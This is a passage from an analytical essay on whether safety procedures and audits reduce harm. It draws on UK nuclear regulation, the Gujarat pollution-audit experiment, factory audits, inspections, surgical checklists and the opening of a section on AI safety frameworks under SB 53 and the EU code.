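Progress has been slower than the government planned. In late July ONR was still waiting for the expert panel's findings, which it wanted before settling its risk framework. *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported in September that ONR and the Environment Agency had told ministers what they had changed or meant to change to speed up licensing. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that by the end of that month the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant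 progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some clarifications, including the definition of risk, were more than 90 days late. ONR also published a policy that month telling inspectors that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law doesn't prescribe. It intends to finish the revised principles by the end of 2026.

Meanwhile, inspectors were still finding ordinary safety problems. ONR's chief inspector reported in October that the industry was operating safely but that its performance varied, according to nuclear-news's *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026). He pointed to industrial safety shortfalls at Sellafield, the country's largest nuclear waste site, and had placed the Hartlepool power station under significantly enhanced attention. The reforms had barely begun, so these problems are little evidence for or against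 them, but they do show why a regulator may hesitate to reduce its requirements.

The campaign to reduce procedure has also added to it. It has produced, or will produce, a panel to oversee the reforms, a commission to settle disputes between regulators, a joint "Proportionality Action Plan" and a set of principles on ways of working. Fingleton also wants regulators to appoint internal challengers, and boards to measure their organisation's culture and arrange independent checks on it. Some of these may well remove more work than they create. ONR already leads a group of six regulators that coordinates work on real projects, according to Innovation News Network. But the new bodies and plans took only months to set up, while most of the old requirements remain.

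### Safety clutter

Fingleton describes what workplace researchers Rae, Provan and colleagues, in *Safety clutter* (2018), call clutter, meaning procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do nothing to make the work itself safer. Their paper traces clutter to duplication, generalisation and over-specification, all of which occur at British nuclear sites. Winfrith's second asbestos licence was an example of duplication. Generalisation means applying a precaution where the danger doesn't exist, as when sites use nuclear procedures for ordinary scaffolding and lifting equipment. Over-specification means prescribing more detail than a task needs, and Fingleton complains of simple operations that require several levels of approval.

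Clutter can survive because it serves purposes other than preventing injury. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes the activities that companies label as safety from the prevention of injury. Some activities change the physical work. Others keep the administration running, demonstrate safety to outsiders or show employees that the company cares about them. A weekly safety meeting that prevents no accidents may still reassure a customer, so a manager who cancels it gives up a real benefit. The theory is hard to test because one can nearly always think of a social purpose for a procedure. An ethnography by Provan and colleagues describes safety professionals as torn between doing safety work and making the work safe. Such a study can show how the pressure operates where the researchers observed it, but not how common it is elsewhere.

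### Why removing a procedure is harder than adding one

Suppose the manager of the diesel depot is considering dropping a useless weekly checklist that takes up £2,000 of staff time a year. The chance of a serious spill is 1% a year with or without it. But if there is a spill after he drops it, investigators will ask why he did so, and he may lose his job. If he would pay £100,000 to avoid that, dropping the checklist costs him £1,000 a year on average, while the £2,000 saving goes to the depot's owner. So he keeps it. He would bear almost none of the cost of adding a second checklist, and after a spill it would show that he had acted. Fingleton makes the same point about the whole nuclear system, which he says can punish failure but can't reward success.

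The manager also can't prove that the checklist is useless. He only had to think of a way it might help to justify adding it, but to justify removing it he has to show that it doesn't help, and serious spills are too rare for him to show this. Suppose the checklist reduces a depot's yearly chance of a spill from 1% to 0.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical confidence, researchers would have to follow about 150,000 depots with the checklist and another 150,000 without it for a year.

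A procedure may also have several owners. If an insurer, a regulator and a customer all rely on the same form, any one of them could have introduced the form, but the depot can't drop it until all three agree. If each has a 70% chance of agreeing and they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is only about one in three.

Even a modest imbalance between adding and removing produces a large pile over time. If a firm adds *a* procedures a year and drops a fraction *r* of the ones it already has, the total stops growing when additions equal removals, which happens at

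number of procedures = *a* / *r*

A firm that starts with no safety procedures, adds six a year and removes 2% of its existing ones each year will have about 165 after 40 years, and the total will keep rising towards 300. If the firm removed 10% a year instead, it would never have more than 60. If it halved the number it added but still removed only 2% a year, the total would rise towards 150.

One remedy is to give each procedure an expiry date, so that someone has to argue for keeping it. This would remove forms that nobody can explain, but it could also remove precautions against rare disasters, because a precaution against something that happens once in 50 years will look useless at almost every review.

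A company that tries removing a safety procedure can measure the staff time saved and perhaps the effect on minor injuries, but no company is large enough to test the effect on serious accidents. The Atomic Weapons Establishment knows what it saved by relaxing a building's earthquake protection, but it may never find out whether the building is less safe.

The closest thing to a success in Fingleton's report is the work at Sellafield. In 2014 six organisations, including the site's operator and its regulators, formed a group to remove obstacles to emptying the old ponds and silos where radioactive waste was stored. Senior people from each organisation met every three months, and Fingleton credits the group with speeding up the removal of fuel from one of the ponds. Similar groups at other sites achieved less, and he suggests they lacked the same urgency. At Sellafield everyone could see that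 leaving the waste in the ponds was dangerous, so an official who insisted on more analysis could also expect to be blamed for the delay.

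## Audits and who pays the auditor

Every new safety rule gives somebody a reason to check compliance, so audits accumulate with the rules. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described their growth in *The Audit Society* (1997). During the 1980s and 1990s, Britain extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools, universities and environmental management. Power argued that as audits spread, auditors shifted from examining the work itself to examining the organisation's system for controlling it.

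Part of the reason is cost. An auditor at the diesel depot could trip the shut-off valve and see whether it closes. Reading the log of valve tests would be quicker, and confirming that the manager has a written procedure for reviewing the log would be quicker still. Someone who knows nothing about valves can make that last check, in much the same way as at a hospital or a bank. But the depot would pass this check even if the valve had been stuck for a year. Haddon-Cave found the same habit among auditors of military safety cases.

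Power thought audits could do harm in two ways. People may produce records for the auditor and carry on working as before, or they may change the work to make it easier to audit, like a teacher who drops whatever the test doesn't cover. Power (2019) later wrote in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that auditing doesn't inherently undermine what an organisation values and may even support it. A theory that allows for both outcomes is hard to refute. Its most testable prediction is that auditors who examine systems will miss problems they would have found by examining the work. If that were the main trouble with audits, having auditors take measurements should largely solve it. But in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors were already supposed to take measurements, and many made up the results.

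### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat set up India's first system of environmental audits by private firms, because government inspections seemed to be failing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that each highly polluting plant had to hire an auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and then sent a report to the plant and to the state's pollution control board, which had about 20,000 plants to regulate.

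The rules included several safeguards, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit team needed four qualified members and a new certificate every two years. It could take on at most 15 plants a year, and its firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report, and could close a plant that didn't file one.

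Proper sampling and laboratory tests cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800) at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and both plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The board's officials believed the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, on the grounds that the board didn't follow them up.

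Auditors had little to gain from honest reporting under this system. A team with 15 clients paying the average price took in 360,000 rupees a year. If it began reporting honestly and a third of its clients left for a more lenient firm, it would lose 120,000 rupees a year and also have to pay for the laboratory work.

### Changing who chose and paid

Duflo and her colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants that had to have a private audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and picked about half at random for the new system. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

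- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

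Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant, but the colleges found 59% of them above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors also failed to identify some very clean plants, probably because it was cheaper to invent an unremarkable figure than to measure a low one.

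For all the pollutants together, Duflo and colleagues' estimates imply roughly these shares of readings within the limit:

| | According to auditors | According to back-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hires its own auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance, but auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

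In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and her colleagues compared each firm's readings across the two systems and found they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new one. The same firms reported more favorably on clients that could drop them, so these results don't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

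### Would any one of the changes have been enough?

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together and had too few plants to test them separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency will win more business even when the colleges sometimes check the readings. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the laboratory. And an auditor who is paid more but never checked can simply keep the extra money.

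The fourth part, the bonus, came a year later, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been declining, then jumped in the season when the bonus began. The other plants had no similar jump. This suggests that the bonus made the reports more accurate, although something else could have changed at the same time.

The bonus was still too small to pay for honest work by itself. Duflo and her colleagues estimate that visiting a plant and taking and testing samples added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, but the highest rate of pay was only 17,500 rupees above the lowest. An auditor who invented every figure and was paid the lowest rate would have kept 35,000 rupees, compared with 26,500 for one who did the work and earned the top rate.

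The fear of losing future work probably made up the difference. If the colleges check each plant with a probability of 20%, an auditor who invents figures for ten plants has an 89% chance of having at least one checked. The board could then strike the firm off, or the researchers could stop sending it plants. The bonus would have mattered more to an auditor who had already taken the samples and was deciding whether to report them truthfully, because truthful reporting would then cost nothing extra.

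### Factories that pay for their own inspection

Clothing and electronics brands also use private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One of the world's largest auditing companies provided its records for 2004 to 2009 on condition of anonymity. In each audit, the auditor answered yes-or-no questions about matters such as child labour, working hours, the minimum wage and blocked fire exits.

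Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. Most factories appeared several times in the data, so Short and colleagues could compare audits of the same factory. The result therefore doesn't simply reflect better factories paying for their own audits. The brand nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that it didn't base the decision on the factory's record.

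Apart from the effect of payment, teams reported fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before, if they had less experience or training, or if they were all men. A returning auditor may look for the problems she found last time, or may have grown friendly with the managers. Training matters because some violations are hard to see. Managers at the auditing company told the researchers that experienced auditors learn to detect child labour even when no children are present.

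Nobody made back-checks at these factories, so a lower count of violations could mean either that the auditor was lenient or that the factory had improved since the last visit. This makes the evidence weaker than Gujarat's. The finding about payment agrees with the Indian results, though, and covers a far wider range of countries and industries. Having the brand pay may be a partial solution, since a brand that depends on a cheap supplier may not want to hear that the supplier's fire exits are locked.

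### Two certificates before two disasters

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. A few weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a standard for working conditions created by a non-profit organisation. Some of the workers died because emergency exits were locked and windows were barred, which Short and her colleagues call clear violations of that standard. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson. The auditors could hardly have foreseen how the fire would start, but they were supposed to check whether people could get out.

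RINA, an Italian company, issued the certificate based on an inspection by a local subcontractor. The audit covered pay, working hours, forced labour, child labour and the factory's management system as well as safety, so the exits were one item among many. Factories usually apply and pay for SA8000 certification themselves, and a certificate helps them win orders from foreign brands. The inspectors may have missed or ignored the locked exits, or a manager who expected the inspection may have unlocked them that day.

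On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine in Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. Vale, the mining company that owned the dam, had hired the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, to assess its stability. TÜV SÜD's engineers had examined the type of failure that later destroyed the dam: liquefaction, in which wet mining waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. They calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against it. At a factor of 1, the forces holding a dam in place only just match those pushing it down. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3, but TÜV SÜD declared the dam stable in 2018.

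Brazilian investigators later released an email that one of the engineers had sent to colleagues in May 2018. He wrote that, strictly, they couldn't declare the dam stable, and he expected Vale to press them to sign anyway. TÜV SÜD also assessed other dams for Vale and so could have lost more than one contract by refusing. Prosecutors allege that Vale had already replaced another consultancy that wouldn't certify the dam. In 2020 they charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide. TÜV SÜD denies that it was legally responsible for the collapse.

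Power's theory fits Karachi better than Brumadinho. A broad audit of a factory's management can easily miss a locked door, but the engineers in Brazil had done the calculation and knew what it meant. A more technical audit wouldn't have helped there, but preventing Vale from choosing or dismissing the engineers might have. Two disasters can't show how often certificates are wrong, because nobody investigates the certified dams and factories where nothing happens.

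### When the firm supplies the measurements

Bank regulation shows that an independent checker may not be enough. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Under Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, large banks could use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed, provided a supervisor approved the model first. Supervisors are public officials whom the banks can't hire or dismiss, so this arrangement avoids the worst feature of the old Gujarat system.

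A bank with an approved model still has a reason to make its loans look safe. Suppose it has lent €1 billion, and lower estimates of risk reduce the capital it must hold from €80 million to €60 million. If shareholders expect 10% a year and lenders accept 4%, replacing that €20 million with borrowed money saves €1.2 million a year. A utility has the opposite incentive, because it earns more when its regulator approves more capital, but both firms know more about their figures than the official who checks them.

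Using records of individual loans in Germany, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) found in *The limits of model-based regulation* that banks systematically understated risk, and that those with more to gain understated it further. An earlier version of the paper put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points, or five to ten more defaults per 1,000 similar loans than the bank had told its supervisor to expect. The banks also charged higher interest on loans they assessed with the new models, which suggests that their loan officers knew the risk was higher than the official estimates.

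The financial crisis could account for some of the unexpected defaults, since most forecasts made before it were too optimistic. But the crisis doesn't easily explain why the error was larger at banks that gained more from the error. The interest rates are also hard to attribute to honest mistakes.

A supervisor can compare estimated default rates with the actual rates a few years later and correct the model, but serious accidents are usually too rare for a safety regulator to do the same.

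Security certificates for software have a different weakness. A common one, ISO 27001, shows that an auditor has examined how a company manages information risks, the kind of audit Power described. The auditor doesn't normally try to break into the company's product, so the certificate can be accurate even if the product has a serious flaw. A customer who reads it as a statement about the product will be misled.

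Recent evidence on how well these audits work is thin. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 people who worked at companies that use AI in their main business. Ten said they had to place blind faith in other firms' compliance. Two of the six who worked in IT infrastructure or security said auditors were under financial pressure to approve companies. Two of the 15 wanted certificates confirmed by measurements. The researchers recruited them through their own professional contacts in Ireland and Britain, so the interviews show that the complaint exists but not how common the problem is. The nearest equivalent of a back-check would be to pay an outsider to attack a random sample of certified products and publish how many attacks succeeded.

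### Cleaner plants or only better reports?

Accurate reports are useful to the public only if somebody acts on them. About six months after the last audits in Gujarat, Duflo and her colleagues measured pollution at plants under both systems, leaving out those that were also in a separate trial of more frequent government inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The standard deviation for one common measure of organic waste in water was 203 milligrams per litre, so a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams, more than the legal limit of 30. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the overall reduction at 28%. All four researchers belong to J-PAL, a research network.

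Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect by almost half. The researchers think those readings are genuine, since the same plants had poor records and high levels of other pollutants.

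The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, but plants moderately above the limit polluted about as much as before, even though their audit reports became more honest. Plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest report because the board rarely took severe action against them. When its own inspectors found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit.

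About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year under either system, often because they claimed that the requirement didn't apply to them. Changing how auditors are paid can't reveal pollution at these plants, because no auditor visits them.

Duflo and her colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and that the cleaner air and water were worth $7,300. The cost estimate excludes the expense of running pollution equipment, and the value of the benefits is uncertain. But on these figures, the reform would still pay for itself if the benefits were only a fifth of the estimate.

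The factory research finding about payment concerns only what auditors reported. A second study by Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) looked at whether working conditions improved. Factories improved more when their auditors were highly trained or the brand took a cooperative approach, and most when both were true. They also improved more when the risk of public exposure was greater. As in Gujarat, the factories' response depended partly on the consequences of a bad report.

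After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,100 factory workers, many brands went further than auditing. They signed a binding agreement to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on fire safety and structural repairs at their suppliers. An auditor can report that a building needs a new staircase, but a factory with a thin profit margin may not be able to afford one.

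Gujarat's pollution board approved a permanent version of the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment. Software now assigns auditors at random, plants pay a fixed fee, and academics recheck some of the audits. The original trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the people doing the rechecks might eventually begin to collude with the auditors. J-PAL's account of the permanent system gives no figures on whether the audit reports have stayed accurate.

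India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules for assigning registered auditors to projects at random. But the auditors' listed duties also include audits commissioned by a project's own developer, so it isn't clear how far random assignment will extend. A new agency will monitor the auditors' performance, but its listed duties don't include repeating a set share of their measurements. The rules also leave the fees to later guidelines. If those guidelines set the fee below the cost of the laboratory tests, even a randomly assigned auditor will save money by inventing the results.

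## When required procedures do reduce harm

Some of Gujarat's dirtiest factories polluted less once their auditors reported honestly, so a required procedure can reduce harm. The best evidence from a rich country comes from workplace inspections in California.

### Random inspections in California

Inspectors often visit a workplace because of an accident or a complaint, which makes it hard to tell what their visits achieve. These workplaces already have more injuries than others, and injury rates tend to fall after a bad year whether or not an inspector comes. From 1996 to 2006, however, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, picked some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected firms with 409 that the agency could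 have picked but didn't, matching them by industry, region and number of employees.

The researchers counted injuries using records of workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, rather than the injury logs that firms keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order firms to fill them in properly, so relying on the logs can make an inspection appear to cause injuries that it only revealed.

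The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year than the others, and their injuries cost 26% less in total. Their average injury therefore cost about 18% less, so the inspections may have prevented serious injuries in particular, though a few expensive claims can shift an average like this. The improvement seems to have lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

Levine (2012) presented the results in testimony to a congressional subcommittee and reported no sign that inspections had hurt the firms. Of the inspected firms, 4.4% had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but the margin of error ran from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise, so the study could have missed a moderate loss. Compensation costs fell by about $6,600 a year per firm. Levine also gave a larger estimate, that each inspection saved employers and their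 insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years, but it depends on a survey in which business executives guessed at the indirect costs of injuries, such as lost production.

Levine also argued that if the rules inspectors enforce were expensive and useless, making firms obey them would have raised costs without preventing injuries. This is a fair argument about the rules as a group, but a few good ones could account for the entire improvement. The trial doesn't separate the effect of correcting violations from that of the inspector's advice, or of managers paying more attention after a visit. It also covered only single-site firms, which had 34 employees on average. An inspector can probably see most of the dangers at such a firm in a day or two, which isn't true of a nuclear power station.

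Levine warned the subcommittee that the evidence was weaker for the Voluntary Protection Programs, a federal scheme that recognises workplaces for how they manage safety. Its members have injury rates far below their industry's average, but they need a below-average rate to join and to stay in. If 100 ordinary firms adopted the scheme's methods and the methods did nothing, some firms would still have fewer injuries two years later by luck. Only those firms could join, so the scheme would appear to have made them safer. Any certificate that goes only to good performers can seem effective for the same reason.

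### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to write plans but not to follow them, so it seems much less likely to work than an inspection. According to *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006), campaigners looked likely to win a law banning or phasing out many chemicals after a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in the town of Woburn, and industry negotiated a planning requirement instead. Fourteen states eventually had similar laws.

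Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 American factories to compare those in the 14 states that required pollution-prevention plans with those elsewhere. Factories that had to write plans reduced the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than the others did. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical. Federal law already required factories across the country to publish their releases, so publicity alone doesn't easily explain the difference.

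*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* covered nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and estimated that state pollution-prevention programmes cut yearly releases by 11–15%, though it counted voluntary programmes as well as compulsory plans. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* put the effect at 24% in states that adopted programmes early and only 5% in states that adopted them late. Residents of the early states may have been more worried about pollution, or firms there more willing to reduce it, in which case the law caused only part of the reduction. Bennear's comparison could have the same weakness, because firms in Massachusetts had recently faced the threat of a ban as well as a duty to plan.

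The factories report their own releases. Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* describes research suggesting that reporting thresholds could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. A plant doesn't have to report a chemical if it uses less than the threshold amount. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds and a plant cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, its releases disappear from the records, although it pollutes almost as much as before. At least 60% of the decline would still be real if the remaining reports were accurate.

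How much a plan reduces pollution depends on what firms do after writing it. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* examined 334,000 projects that 21,550 facilities carried out to reduce pollution at its source. The average project cut releases of the chemical it targeted by 9–16% in the first year. Changing raw materials reduced releases, but better control of inventory, which is closer to record-keeping, had no detectable effect.

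A plant that wastes fewer chemicals also spends less on buying them. If those savings are why firms act on plans they could ignore, the gains should slow once firms have made the cheap changes.

### Longer reviews and safer reactors

Nuclear operators must produce far more documents than a Massachusetts factory, and they can't start a reactor until the regulator is satisfied. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, asked whether American reactors that went through longer reviews were safer afterwards. He counted the reports that operators of 115 reactors had to file between 1984 and 2020 after events such as unplanned shutdowns and failures of safety equipment. When the review for an operating licence took 1% longer, the reactor later had about 0.4% fewer of these events.

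Reviews became much longer in the 1970s. Those that finished before a court ruling in 1971, which made the regulator study environmental effects more thoroughly, had taken 21 months on average. Those that began after it took 82 months, or 3.9 times as long. Benson's estimate implies that this increase would multiply the number of reported events by

3.9^(−0.4) ≈ 0.58

which is a reduction of 42%. Since 2001 the average reactor has had about four events a year, so 42% would be fewer than two, and most of these events are minor.

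Benson doesn't claim that the longer reviews caused the difference. The regulator reviewed each application while the utility was still building, so a long review may partly reflect slow construction. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, for example, construction paused after the utility applied for its licences. Poor workmanship could also distort the comparison, but probably by making scrutiny look less useful than it was, because a badly built reactor would attract more scrutiny and then have more events.

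Benson compared reactors of similar age in the same years and allowed for their size and their builders' experience. In further checks that also allowed for construction costs and reactor design, the estimated reduction for a 1% longer review stayed between 0.27% and 0.51%. But the operators write the event reports, and a company that has spent nearly seven years answering the regulator's questions may also have learned which events it doesn't have to report.

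Benson found no link between safety and the length of the earlier review for a construction permit, or the number of documents that state governments filed. The number of amendments to a reactor's safety reports made no apparent difference either. Benson suspects that the regulator demanded the most amendments from the weakest designs and brought them up to the standard of the rest, which would mean that the extra paperwork did help. He thinks the review for the operating licence may have mattered more because utilities often applied for a construction permit before they had finished the design. Reviewers at the later stage could examine the details of a nearly complete plant.

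Even if longer reviews prevent minor events, they may not be worth their cost. On the half-built £5 billion power station in the earlier example, five years of delay would cost £1.5 billion in financing. Few people would pay that to avoid two minor events a year. The case for such a long review depends on whether it also prevents serious accidents, and Benson's method can't detect that because serious accidents are too rare.

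### One checklist, two results

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is a much smaller procedure, with 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity, that the operating team goes through together. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths had fallen by nearly half at hospitals that introduced it. Britain's National Health Service started a national programme within weeks.

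The Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist in 2010. By the hospitals' own count, they used one in 92% of operations that spring and in at least 98% from then on. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 100,000 operations before the checklists arrived with a similar number afterwards, at 101 hospitals:

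| | Before checklist | After checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2009 study | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, 2009 study | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Many of the Ontario operations were minor, but even among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%. A change this small could be due to chance. If the overall fall was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would easily justify such a cheap procedure. The Ontario data are hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the one in 2009, but they are consistent with a reduction of up to about a fifth.

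One explanation is that staff at Ontario's hospitals ticked off checklist items without doing them. Lucian Leape of Harvard argued this in an editorial, which The Hospitalist covered under the heading *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations, and deaths fell only among those patients. But surgical teams are probably more likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already in more danger. Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* points out that the hospitals in the 2009 study hadn't followed every item either, so incomplete use can't be the whole explanation.

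Training may have made the difference. Apart from the 2009 study, the studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much broader set of checks. Ontario didn't require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort when they introduced the checklist.

The 2009 study may also have overestimated the checklist's benefit. Haynes and colleagues compared the same hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist, without a control group, and staff who know that researchers are watching may take more care. Hospitals with good results are also more likely to publish them. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. If each hospital had chosen whether to publish its results, the checklist might well have seemed more effective.

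Several Canadian supporters of the checklist, one of whom had travelled the country helping hospitals adopt it, objected to the Ontario study's methods and conclusions in an article published by Longwoods. The ministry relied on hospitals' own reports that staff used the checklist in 98% of operations, much as Gujarat's pollution board had relied on auditors the factories chose. Observers in a random sample of operating theatres could have shown whether that figure was accurate.

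### Documents that a court can read

Another argument for compulsory documents is that they record what a firm knew. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments should be able to require AI developers to document their risk assessments, security measures and plans for shutting systems down. Officials would see the full documents, the public would see an edited version, and courts could compare one developer's documents with another's. A firm can't easily plead ignorance after an accident if its own files describe the danger, so it has a reason to deal with the danger beforehand.

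Suppose a spill at a diesel depot would cost the owner £500,000 in damages, or £2 million if the files show he knew drivers were wedging the valve open. The chance of a spill is 2% a year, and preventing it would cost £30,000 a year. With nothing on file, ignoring the danger costs him an average of £10,000 a year, so he does nothing. Once the danger is on file, that average rises to £40,000, and he pays to prevent the spill.

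The owner therefore has a strong reason to keep the danger out of the files. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this problem, quoting a legal guide's warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design fault may later implicate the company. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 American case, as a precedent for companies losing in court because of risks they had discussed internally. They propose making the documents compulsory and having outsiders examine them. For the depot, a one-in-ten yearly chance of a £250,000 fine for leaving out the wedged valve would be enough, because it would raise the average cost of silence to £35,000.

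In the late 1980s, the US federal safety agency fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large factories then more than doubled, according to Levine. Firms had apparently been leaving out many injuries, and the fines made them record more.

But an inspector can check an injury log against medical bills or ask the workers. An engineer's suspicion leaves no such trace, and a firm can avoid running the test that would confirm it. A law that requires a risk assessment still leaves the firm much choice about where to look. Writing a danger down doesn't guarantee action either, as the engineer's email about the Brumadinho dam showed.

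Casper and colleagues argue from reasoning and legal examples, but don't measure how often firms fix dangers because they had to record them. They also regard unnecessary paperwork as a negligible risk compared with the dangers of AI. Britain's nuclear industry shows that paperwork can become a considerable cost when regulators and firms keep adding requirements.

### What the successes have in common

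Outside checks have the strongest support, because researchers have tested them with random assignment in California and Gujarat. But they may not always be necessary, since the planning laws seem to have reduced pollution without anyone making firms follow their plans.

The evidence that a procedure has to change the physical work to reduce harm is weaker. The data on source-reduction projects support this, but firms chose their own projects, and those that changed their raw materials may have differed in other ways from those that improved their inventory control. The idea that reviewers need to see a nearly finished design comes mainly from Benson's plausible but untested interpretation of his results.

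Procedures might also work better when people adopt them willingly. The larger effect in states that acted early fits this idea, as does the contrast between the 2009 checklist study and Ontario's mandate. But Urbach and colleagues found no real difference in results between Ontario hospitals that had adopted checklists early and those that waited.

In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash reviewed four empirical studies of rules and programmes that target how firms manage themselves. They concluded that such measures can work but are unlikely to be reliable enough to serve as the main form of environmental protection. They say the factors that may matter include the incentives attached to a plan, whether firms have to carry it out, and how much information outsiders receive.

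In each apparent success, somebody was also counting the harm, whether in compensation claims, pounds of chemicals or reactor events. Counting may help procedures work, because managers can see whether they are making progress. But researchers can detect an improvement only where there is enough harm to count, so the successes they find would all involve counting even if it made no difference.

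## Safety documents at frontier AI companies

AI safety documents mostly concern disasters that haven't happened, such as an epidemic caused by a weapon that an AI system helped to design, so nobody can count them the way Massachusetts counted pounds of chemicals. The technology also differs between companies and changes every few months. By Coglianese and Lazer's test, regulators should choose process-based rules in these conditions, and American states and the European Union have done so. Their rules apply to "frontier" companies, which build the most capable AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known.

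### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to send a state office regular summaries of the risks from models that only their own staff use. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act places duties on companies whose models pose "systemic" risks, and a company can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

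| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Safety framework | Safety framework | Safety framework and a report on each model |
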